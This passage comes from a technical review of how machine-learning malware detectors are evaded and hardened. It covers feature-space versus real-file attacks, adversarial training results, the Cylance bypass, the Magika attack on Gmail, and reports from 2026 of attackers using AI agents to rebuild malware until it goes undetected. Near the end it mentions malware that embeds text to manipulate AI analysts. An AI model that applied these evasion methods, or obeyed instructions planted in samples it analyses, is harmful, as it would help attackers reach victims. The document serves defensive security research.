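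The certified version needs an expert to keep the list of edits up to date as attackers' abilities change. ERDALT takes its list from 1,033 altered programs, so it may fail against an edit that none of them contains. Those programs and the test attacks appear to come from the same software package. If so, the 96% mostly measures resistance to kinds of edit found in its training examples.

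## Attack experiments with working files

Gimenez and colleagues tested ERDALT's robustness with an attack experiment. In such an experiment, researchers edit malicious files that a detector flags, then count how many it labels harmless. Even one edited file that still works and is labeled harmless is enough to show that the detector has a weakness.

A failed attack shows much less because, like the random trials described earlier, it puts an upper bound only on the success rate of the same attack with the same time limit. A different attack might succeed on every file.

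### Conditions for a realistic attack

Pierazzi and colleagues argue that anyone who designs an attack on real files should state four conditions in advance:

- **Available transformations:** the edits that the attacker can make automatically, for example adding content but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics:** the behaviour that must stay the same, and a set of tests that compare the original file with the edited one.
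- **Plausibility:** what the edited file must look like to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the filters that the edit must survive. If A is a filter that removes unused code and T is the edit, then A(T(z)) = T(z), so the filter finds nothing to remove.

An attack can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, adding data after the end of a program does not change how the program runs, but a detector that discards such data before scoring the file will undo the attack.

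Even an attack that meets all four conditions can fail because of the side-effect features η described earlier. Suppose a detector flags files with a score above 0, and a malicious file scores 1.0. By itself, one extra system function would lower the score by 1.2, to −0.2. But the code needed to support that function changes other features, which raises the score by 0.4. The edited file scores 0.2, and the detector still flags it. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that adding the same content to two programs can have different side effects.

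They also prove how attacks on feature vectors relate to attacks on files. Let Ω be the set of feature changes that count as possible. If some working file evades the detector, then some change in Ω must also evade it when applied to the feature vector. So if no change in Ω evades the detector, no working file does. Proofs over feature vectors rely on this second statement, which holds only if Ω contains every change that a real edit can cause.

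Finding a change in Ω that fools the detector guarantees a real attack only under a much stronger condition, that the attacker can make every change in Ω exactly and without side effects. An attacker who can set each pixel of a picture independently comes close to meeting this condition, but one who is editing a program usually does not.

Pierazzi and colleagues then attacked the linear Android detector Drebin and a hardened version called Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly over the features, so an attacker has to change more of them. Before the attack, Drebin flagged 5,330 (90%) of 5,952 malicious test apps and Sec-SVM flagged 4,108 (69%). The researchers copied code from harmless apps into the malicious ones, where it never runs, and every app that their editing tool could process evaded both detectors. Most edits took less than 100 seconds.

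Sec-SVM forced the attack to change more features. But one block of added code can change many features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that the original tests of Sec-SVM, which counted changed features, overestimated its robustness.

### Training on artificial changes to protect against real ones

Sec-SVM relies on the shape of its weights. A more common defence is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data. In its standard form, training looks for the weights that minimise the average, over all training samples x, of

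max { loss(x′) : x′ in S(x) }

Finding the maximum loss over the perturbation set S(x) is usually impractical, so adversarial training uses the worst point that an attack can find. The loss at that point is only a lower bound on the maximum, so adversarial training provides no guarantee. The verified training that Chen and colleagues applied to PDF detectors uses an upper bound instead.

For a box with half-width ε, the usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the box and repeats the step

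x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇loss(x′)) )

The gradient ∇loss shows whether raising or lowering each feature increases the loss. The attack moves every feature by α in that direction, and Π moves any feature outside the box back to its edge. The resulting feature vector may not belong to any file.

Artificial examples are attractive because they are quick to make. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.002 seconds for one artificial example made with PGD and 45.3 seconds for one edited Windows program that a sandbox had checked. If training on artificial examples also protected against edited programs, developers could save most of that time.

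### PDF detectors

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on four PDF detectors. All four are support vector machines, a type of classifier that is not a neural network. SL2013 and Hidost check which paths occur in a document's tree of objects. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of the document's content and metadata. One version keeps the numerical values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

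The real attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF, and runs the variants in a sandbox to check that they are still malicious. Tong and colleagues hardened each detector by repeatedly attacking it, adding the resulting variants to its training data and retraining it. In one series they attacked with EvadeML, and in another they changed the feature vectors directly. The table shows the share of 100 malicious test documents for which EvadeML failed against the hardened detectors.

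| Detector | Not hardened | Hardened on feature vectors | Hardened on EvadeML | Feature vectors, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (6,087 paths) | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
| Hidost (961 paths) | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | 96% | – |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100% | 100% | not needed | 100% |

Training on artificial changes partly protected SL2013 and Hidost. EvadeML still succeeded on 38 of the 100 documents against SL2013 and 30 against Hidost, compared with 4 and 2 after training on EvadeML itself. For the numerical PDFRate, training on artificial changes worked at least as well as training on real ones, although the hardened detector did worse on unaltered files at low false positive rates. Converting the same 135 features to yes-or-no values stopped EvadeML without any hardening.

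The last column of the table suggests why the protection was incomplete. Tong and colleagues looked for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function, such as the path to a script that runs when the document opens. They found eight in SL2013, seven in Hidost and four in the yes-or-no PDFRate. When the artificial attack was free to change these features, it could remove the script's path from a vector that was still labelled "malicious", so the detector trained on examples that no working malware resembles. Keeping the conserved features fixed raised the result for SL2013 from 62% to 87% and for Hidost from 70% to 100%.

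The results depend heavily on which features are fixed. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features related to JavaScript, as an expert might, SL2013 reached 100% but Hidost reached only 53%, worse than with no fixed features.

Training on one real attack did not reliably protect against others. The detectors trained on EvadeML mostly failed against an attack that places malicious code inside harmless documents. They also failed against evasive examples generated by MalGAN, a neural network, and in most cases caught none. Detectors hardened on feature vectors, with conserved features held fixed, caught all the MalGAN examples. But those examples were also feature vectors, which Tong and colleagues never turned into PDF files, so this comparison favours the detectors trained on feature vectors.

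Another attack exploited a bug in PDFRate's feature extraction software, so the features no longer matched the document's contents. A detector using only the four conserved features caught none of the attack files. The hardened yes-or-no version, which used all 135 features, still resisted the attack on 98% of the files.

### Windows programs, network traffic and text

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no such benefit for Windows malware. Their detector was a random forest with 24,222 features. The real attack, AIMED, makes ten changes to a program file and runs the result in a sandbox. For hardening, they used AIMED and three artificial attacks. The first was PGD. The second, MoEvA2, searches for evasive vectors that satisfy basic rules, such as that a program's individual imports cannot outnumber its total imports. The third was MoEvA2 without the rules. Each attack generated its examples from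 the same 1,500 malicious files.

| Retrained on | Examples that satisfy the rules | Accuracy on unaltered files | Accuracy on malware edited by AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered examples | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

With about 1,069 test files, the margin of error is roughly 2.6 percentage points, so none of the artificial attacks had a measurable effect. Using 6,000 artificial examples instead of 1,500 did not help either. Even the vectors that satisfied every rule gave no protection, so ruling out obviously impossible vectors is not enough.

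A random forest has no gradient, so Dyrmishi and colleagues calculated the PGD examples on a separate neural network. This weakens the PGD result, because those examples may not have exposed the forest's own vulnerabilities. However, MoEvA2, which needs no gradient, did no better.

To explain the failure, they compared the direction in which each attack moves a file's feature vector. If a is the change from the real attack and b the change from the artificial one, their cosine similarity is

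cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity between two changes is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For malware, it averaged only 0.39 for each artificial attack. AIMED's real edits also moved the vectors much further. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the length of each change by the distance to the nearest correctly classified harmless file. The average was 42.26 for AIMED and at most 0.02 for the artificial attacks. A few extreme files may account for much of AIMED's average, because the published standard deviations include 629, which seems to be AIMED's.

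The attacks also changed different features. PGD changed almost all of them slightly, while MoEvA2 mainly changed byte frequencies. AIMED changed 266 features in every example, many of them related to imports. Training a detector on an artificial attack that changes only byte frequencies does not expose it to the other feature changes that accompany them in a real edit.

Dyrmishi and colleagues got a very different result for botnets, which are networks of infected computers under an attacker's control. They tested neural networks that detect botnet traffic against FENCE, an attack that preserves the relations between traffic features. Without hardening, the detectors correctly classified 0%, 85% and 71% of the altered samples in three collections. After training on PGD examples, they classified all of them correctly, although none of the PGD examples satisfied the rules for real traffic.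 The cosine similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97. In the collection they examined most closely, both attacks changed the number of bytes sent through one network port more than any other feature.

This is the clearest case in which artificial training gave full protection, but FENCE works on feature vectors too. Its changes are meant to correspond to possible traffic, though the experiment did not send that traffic over a network. Text classifiers gained only partial protection. Training one classifier on sentences with misspelled words raised its accuracy against a synonym-substitution attack from 5% to 9%, while training it on that attack raised its accuracy to 18%.

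### Robustness in one space without the other

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested both directions on Windows malware. They studied AdvDA, a neural network detector that adapts to new malware by learning features that look alike in old and new files. They attacked it with PGD, which had full access to the network, and with MalGuise, which used only the detector's scores. MalGuise rearranges the flow of a program's code without changing its behaviour.

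PGD succeeded against the original detector every time, while MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time. The best training on PGD examples cut PGD's success rate to 3.2% but did not improve protection against MalGuise. Training on programs edited by MalGuise cut that attack's success rate to 5.1% but left the detector fully vulnerable to PGD.

A test in feature space can therefore understate or overstate a detector's robustness. The original AdvDA looked defenceless against PGD, although it stopped most of the edited programs. After PGD training it looked robust, but its protection against those programs had not improved.

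The same caution applies to proofs over boxes. A proof is stronger than surviving a PGD attack because it rules out every attack that PGD could find in the box. But many real edits leave the box, as in the earlier examples with 39 features and three grey levels.

When Li and colleagues altered only the newer programs in the training data, MalGuise's success rate fell to 5.1%, with little loss of malware detection and little extra training time. Altering the older programs as well reduced the success rate to 3.2%, but malware detection fell by 32% to 44% and training took 76.8 times as long.

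### Attacks on image-based detectors

Attackers who target byteplot detectors can borrow methods from image research, but the altered file must still work as a program. *COPYCAT* (2019) points out that an earlier attack allowed changes anywhere in the file and so corrupted the program's code. Such an attack does not meet the requirement to preserve the program's behaviour, even if the detector labels every altered image harmless.

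Other attacks change parts of the file that the program never uses, such as padding at the end. The program still works, but Benkraouda, Qian and colleagues (2021) note in *Attacks on Visualization-Based Malware Detection* that a simple filter can remove the changes before classification. To keep the program working and get past such a filter, they designed an attack that adds instructions with no effect on the program's results. It chooses these instructions with the help of an attack on the image network. A filter that discards padding or unused header space does not remove them.

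Benkraouda and colleagues attacked a convolutional network with an overall accuracy of 99%, and the attack succeeded for 98% of the files. They tested one detector on one public collection, so the success rate does not apply to every image network. The result shows that the detector's accuracy on unaltered byteplots gave it almost no protection against the attack, and that filtering out unused bytes would not have fixed the problem.

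### Adversarial training for raw-byte detectors

Adversarial training on real edits takes a lot of computing time because the software must edit many programs each time the network changes. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues calculated that one pass through their training data would have taken about 31 years with an existing attack that needed 4,424 seconds per program. They made the attacks faster, stopped each one early, and used more than 140 parallel processes on 13 servers. Training then took between one and ten days.

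They trained MalConv against attacks that relocate pieces of code, replace instructions with equivalent ones, or append data to the file. All three attacks had full access to the network. The test used 100 malicious programs and repeated each attack five times. An attack succeeded if the file's score fell below the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The first three columns of figures give the attacks' success rates, so lower is better.

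| Training | Relocated code | Replaced instructions | Appended data | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Random edits of the same kind | 78% | 26% | 79% | – |
| The same attack, best result | 5% | 6% | 30% | 90–95% |
| All three attacks together | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |

Training on random edits helped little, for the same reason that random tests rarely find a failure. Training on optimised edits helped much more, even when the optimisation was weak. Training on a single round of the code-relocation attack cut the success rate of the full attack, which runs for up to 200 rounds, from 90% to 30%.

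Stronger training examples sometimes made the network worse. When Lucas and colleagues raised the limit on appended data in the training examples from 1% to 5% of the file's size, the share of unaltered malware that the network caught fell from 96% to 17%. The threshold also changed, and the attacks succeeded more often than before.

They also tried artificial changes with an approach called Greedy training, which overwrites the most influential 1% of a file's bytes and usually destroys the program. This reduced the success rates of the three attacks by 26%, 16% and 36% respectively, so some protection carried over to working files. But the network then caught only 86% of unaltered malware. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, which looks for faster training methods, describes Greedy training as promising but far less effective.

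Lucas and colleagues tested the network trained on all three attacks against a mixture of edits it had not trained on, such as new sections and changed section names. It correctly classified only 49% of the edited malware, though this was better than the 23% for ordinary MalConv. In the main tests, files could grow by at most 5%, but an attacker can append far more.

More varied training examples may help detectors resist unfamiliar attacks. In *REPLICANT*, a program learns by trial and error how to edit Android malware, and the variants it produces while learning are used to train detectors. Detectors trained on these variants resisted an unfamiliar attack better than detectors trained on variants optimised one file at a time. Their initial performance on unaltered apps fell, but four of the seven detectors did better as malware changed over time.

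### Evidence that the edited files still worked

All of these success rates assume that the edited file still works as malware. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) distinguishes a file that follows the rules of the PE format, one that also runs, and one that still carries out its original malicious actions. Only the third kind is useful to an attacker, and the experiments above provide different kinds of evidence that their edited files qualify.

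| Study | Files | Evidence of preserved behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | PDF | EvadeML ran variants in a sandbox and looked for malicious behaviour; MalGAN examples were never made into files |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Windows | AIMED ran each edited program in a sandbox |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | Android | Added code never runs; edited apps installed and started on an emulator |
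| Benkraouda and colleagues | Windows, as images | Added instructions have no effect on the program's state |
| Lucas and colleagues | Windows | Assumed from the design of the edits |
| Li and colleagues | Windows | Edits designed to preserve behaviour and follow the PE format |

A sandbox run is the most direct evidence, but it covers only what the program does during that run. Tong and colleagues therefore started with documents whose malicious behaviour the sandbox had reliably detected. Pierazzi and colleagues call their emulator check a "smoke test" because it did not explore every part of each app.

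A software error can make an edit that should be harmless break a program. While speeding up the attacks, Lucas and colleagues found that the existing code sometimes changed the same bytes twice, which could have damaged some files. Fixing this did not noticeably reduce the attacks' success, so the error probably had little effect on earlier results. They also report that five of the seven edits in their test of unfamiliar attacks occasionally produced invalid programs, so the 49% and 23% may include some files that no attacker could use.

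Broken files can inflate a success rate. If 90 of 100 edited files evade a detector but 30 of those 90 no longer work, the real success rate is 60%. Leaving out files that the editing tool cannot handle also inflates the rate. Pierazzi and colleagues report 100% success among apps that their tool processed without errors, so an attacker using that tool could disguise a smaller share of all detected malware.

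*DroidBreaker* (2026) found this problem in much of the earlier work on Android. Many of the attacks it examines break the app's intended behaviour, and incomplete tests missed this, so the published success rates were too high. Few of the attacks have public code, which makes the results hard to check.

*Tarallo* (2025) attacks detectors that use a program's sequence of system calls. It first measures how often the network misclassifies an altered sequence. It then modifies the malware itself, runs it again, and tests whether the newly recorded behaviour evades the detector. Reporting these two results separately shows the gap between them. Whether the modified program keeps its original function is a separate question in the experiment, which used 35 virtual machines running Windows 7.

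## Evidence from detectors in use

Most of the attack experiments above target a single model, but the malware protection that customers buy is a chain of programs, and the model is only one of them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) stress this difference between a model and the system around it. In some systems, an input that matches a known signature never reaches a model.

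### A product as a chain

Products differ in which parts they have and the order in which they use them. The table lists common parts and how each affects a proof that a model flags every altered version of a file in some perturbation set.

| Part of the product | What it does | Effect on a proof about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacker and parser | Restore compressed content and compute the model's inputs | An edit may change what they extract |
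| Signatures | Block files that match known malware | None, but they may catch files the model misses |
| Router | Chooses a scanner for each type of file | The file may never reach the model |
| Allow list | Passes trusted programs or publishers | It may overrule the model |
| Other models | Score the same file in other ways | The product may average the scores |
| Behaviour monitoring | Stops programs that act maliciously | None, but it may catch files the model misses |
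| Human analysts | Review uncertain cases | An analyst may dismiss a correct alert |

If the product blocks a file whenever any part flags it, the proof extends to the whole product, as long as the file reaches the model and the parser works as the proof assumes. Other ways of combining the parts can break the guarantee. Suppose a product averages two models' scores and blocks files that average above 0.5, and a verifier has proved that the first model's score stays above 0.6 for every altered version of a file. If an edit lowers the second model's score to 0.1, the average can fall to about 0.35, and the file passes.

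Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika, a neural network that helps Gmail identify the file types of attachments. Gmail first checks attachments against signatures, then identifies each file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents. Magika examines only 512 bytes from each of the start, middle and end of a file. Nasr and colleagues used the network's gradients to choose new values for bytes that do not affect how the file works. By changing at most 13 bytes, they made Magika misidentify 90% of files in the seven formats they tested. A proof about the PDF scanner does not apply to a PDF that is sent to a different scanner.

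They also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, and it arrived. But they had chosen a file that popular antivirus products already missed, and they had to remove ".pdf" from its name because Gmail appears to send files with that ending to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classifies them. They tested only one file, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks would get through Gmail.

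Gmail was using the same weights as the public version of Magika, so attackers had full access to the network. Retraining from a different random starting point cut the success rate of 10-byte attacks from 90% to 35%, although an attacker who trained several substitute networks could regain much of the difference. Google then deployed a stronger defence, against which even a well-resourced attacker needs 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. These measured results don't guarantee that other attacks would fail. Random deletion could in principle certify a router against 13 overwritten bytes, but it would have to delete about 95% of the input, leaving Magika with about 77 bytes.

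Later parts of a chain can also correct an earlier one's mistake. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) describes a fake recipe program that reached more than 50 customers of Palo Alto Networks, the security company that Unit 42 is part of. The program carried a signature from a little-known company, which at first kept static detection from flagging it. Other checks detected the unusual signer and the file's near-maximum entropy, and a sandbox run then confirmed it was malware. Unit 42 reports that the program never ran successfully on a protected machine.

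### The Cylance case

In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber disclosed a weakness in CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied on a neural network. Adding certain text strings to a malicious file usually made the product classify it as harmless. The CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, published the official account, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). It reports that the method worked on about 85% of the malicious files the researchers tried, including some from well-known families such as Zeus and Dridex. Cylance found a rate of 50% in its own tests.

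Even at the lower rate, an attacker with five malicious programs would get at least one past the product 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵) if the outcomes were independent. The CERT Coordination Center judged that the effort would be low at either rate, since the attacker does not have to rewrite the malware.

Neither the centre nor BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, gave an accuracy score for the product in its account. Even a very high score would not have revealed the weakness, because ordinary test files would almost never trigger it. The same is true of the imaginary detector described earlier, which passes any file with a secret ending.

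The same strings worked on many unrelated files, so the fault lay in something the model had learned about files in general. With local robustness proofs, analysts would have had to look for it one sample at a time. A global property that adding text never lowers a file's malice score would rule it out for all files at once. A monotone detector has this property if added text can only raise its feature values, but Cylance had designed its combination of models partly to recognise harmless software, which monotone detectors largely cannot do.

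BlackBerry (2019) replied three days after the disclosure. It disputed that the bypass was universal and said that it affected only one anti-malware component, in certain circumstances. The company made three changes:

- The parser now checks for signs that someone has manipulated the features.
- The model detects when certain features have too much influence on the score.
- The model no longer uses the features that were easiest to manipulate.

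The last change matches the remedy used by Incer and colleagues and by Gimenez and colleagues, who dropped features that an attacker can easily alter. BlackBerry also pointed to other layers of protection that it sold, including memory defence, script control and a monitoring service staffed by people.

Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had "fully remediated" the problem. The centre expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular strings from working and to make similar ones harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still use the remaining features to evade the detector. It inferred this from attacks on other neural networks, such as those for face recognition. Neither Cylance nor the centre published a success rate for attacks on the patched product.

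Skylight put much of the blame on the parts of the product outside the model. According to Dark Reading's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Skylight objected that the product had no backup signatures or rules to check the model's conclusion. The CERT Coordination Center advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning. SecurityWeek reported that Skylight believed other AI-based products were also vulnerable but had not tested its method on them.

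### Do real attackers use the methods in research papers?

An attacker who copied Skylight's method would only have had to append text. This fits the view of Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers choose the easiest method that works, which rarely involves calculating gradients. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that building a tool to produce many different attacks with no obvious common mark is harder than the optimisation. Berlin also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when more common attacks already get past detectors.

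In slides for a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues reported finding no incident caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They then examined web pages from a security company's phishing detector, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that have been known for decades.

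This sample could easily have missed stronger attacks. It contained only pages near the detector's threshold, whereas a successful attack may give a page such a harmless score that nobody reviews it. The pages were also phishing sites, and attackers who write malware may work differently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* acknowledges that nobody can rule out powerful attackers in future, and the answer in the slides to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection, also says that no concrete evidence of such attacks exists, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this and so adds no new observations.

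A 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors shows how hard it is to measure an attacker's effort. It rewarded teams for using few queries to the detector. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to hand in its solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Papers that count only queries leave out skilled people's working time, which may cost more than the queries.

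Nasr and colleagues give the clearest example of gradients being worthwhile to an attacker. Disguising malware from a sophisticated scanner is laborious, but because Magika's weights are freely available, an attacker could avoid that scanner by changing a few bytes. Their attack was an authorised experiment, so it shows that the method can be worth using, but not that criminals use it.

The dispute also matters less for proofs than for defences against a particular attack algorithm, because a proof holds however the attacker searches the perturbation set. Evidence that real attackers mostly append text would be a reason to prove robustness to that change.

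### When robustness is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, approach the question from the defender's side. They argue that most companies should not build robust models, because attacks are rare and changes elsewhere in the system often cost less. Their model compares the expected cost of errors. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of an error on an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs. Solving their equation for the largest loss of accuracy z at which the robust model still breaks even gives

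z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With equal costs, k is 1 and the formula reduces to z = pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

The result depends heavily on how harmful a successful attack is compared with an ordinary error. The non-negative version of MalConv lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4%. If both are equally harmful, that loss is worthwhile only if at least 5% of all files are attacks of the kind it resists. If a successful attack is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.05%, or one file in 1,900. Raff, Benaroch and Farris acknowledge that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude, and that some uses justify a robust model. Their formula also leaves out the cost of training and treats false alarms and missed malware alike, which is a serious simplification when nearly all files are harmless.

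### AI-linked malware in 2026

Berlin assumed that producing many different attacks takes expensive engineering. AI systems that write code could make this cheaper, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12, or 3%, on its customers' computers. Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that researchers believe its developer wrote partly with AI. Most of the other samples were demonstrations, tests by security teams, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it. Unit 42 concluded that AI had changed how people write malware but had not helped the malware evade detection, and that existing methods had caught every sample used against a customer.

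The 3% is not an estimate of how much malware involves AI. The collection even included cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in their file names, and a narrower definition could give a different share. Unit 42 also searched for exact copies of the 405 files, so it would not have counted a rebuilt version with different bytes. FunkSec's developer compiled the seven versions within six days, which suggests such variants are easy to make. Unit 42 published the report in August 2026, but its data from customers' computers end in June 2025.

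Arctic Wolf, another security company, reports that signature-based antivirus products detected nothing malicious in 39% of its AI-assisted samples when it collected them. It linked only 1.4% of this malware to known targeted attacks. The two companies' figures are compatible because a new file can evade signatures but never reach a victim, or reach one and then trigger behaviour monitoring.

A later case is more worrying. CyberScoop reported that attackers had used AI agents to rewrite malware after security products detected it. The first-hand source is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which the AI company describes how attackers misused its model Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic connects to Russian espionage, had automated the following cycle:

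1. AI agents checked whether any security product detected the group's malware.
2. If one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware.
3. They repeated this until the malware went undetected.
4. The group then put the new version on servers from which victims would download it.

The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Some of its malware also froze security updates on the victim's machine to keep new signatures from arriving. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can develop them. Its account omits the names of the security products, the number of rebuilds and the share that escaped detection. The account is good evidence that attackers use this method, but it does not show how well the method works against any particular detector.

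The case does not contradict Unit 42's findings, because the data from customers' computers end about six months before the period Anthropic covers. Counts of malicious files can also miss attacks in which AI agents break into systems directly. Unit 42 was investigating one such attack. According to CyberScoop, the attacker's agents exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses at one company in under 10 hours.

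Some malware now carries text aimed at AI analysts. One example, in WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026), is a decoy request for help with a nuclear weapon. However, Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, found that the best of these techniques worked in only about 35% of test runs.

### Why rewritten programs fall outside the proofs

The rebuilding cycle undermines the assumption, made in most of the proofs, that the altered file stays close to the original. Nasr and colleagues point out that malware has no natural limit on how much it can change, as long as it still does the same damage.

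Rebuilding a program from altered source code can change its instructions, their order, the sizes of its sections and the functions it imports. Changing 1% of the bytes in the 65,536-byte example program takes about 655 edits, nearly five times the median radius of 137 that Huang and colleagues certified with 99.5% deletion. The window certificates of Gibert and colleagues reach zero when an attacker overwrites half of the file. A monotone detector's guarantee covers changes of any size, but it assumes that feature values never fall, and a rewrite can remove imports and strings.

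Enlarging the perturbation set to include every program with the same behaviour would not work either. A theorem that Henry Rice proved in the 1950s implies that no program can always decide a question about what other programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all of them. A static detector whose verdict never changed under any rewrite that preserves behaviour would be answering such a question, so it would have to flag every program or none. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory and all possible rewrites, so a guarantee against a limited list of rewriting methods is still possible.

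Without a guarantee, the defender depends on the detector's recall for new versions, and the attacker can improve the odds by making more of them. If a detector catches 99% of rebuilt versions and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 versions escapes detection is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 versions, it is about 95%. Real versions resemble one another, which may help the detector, but the agents can also learn from each failure. Behaviour monitoring may still catch a version that the detector misses, since the attacker wants the rewritten program to do the same harm.

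### What vendors can observe

Security companies decide which cases to publish, and they have products to sell. Anthropic states that it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Unit 42's finding that Palo Alto Networks blocked every sample comes from the company's own records. Blocking all 12 samples on customers' computers would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, even if the samples had been independent random draws from a larger population. Seven of the 12 belonged to one family, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent samples would.

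Successful evasions are harder to count because they may trigger no alert. Suppose 1,000 malicious files reach a company's customers. The company's detector blocks 900, investigators later discover 60 that it missed, and nobody finds the other 40. The true detection rate is 90%, but the company can only calculate 900 out of 960, or about 94%. If it counts only the files its detector flagged, it will report 100%.

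AI companies have a similar gap in what they can observe. Anthropic disclosed an earlier campaign in November 2025, and Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out that the company caught the attack only because the attackers were using its platform. It would not have had this visibility if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

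Later discoveries can recover some of the missing evidence, and they were the source of the challenge set in *EMBER2024*. Investigators of break-ins could also record which malicious files each product had allowed to run. These records would still omit malware that nobody discovers.
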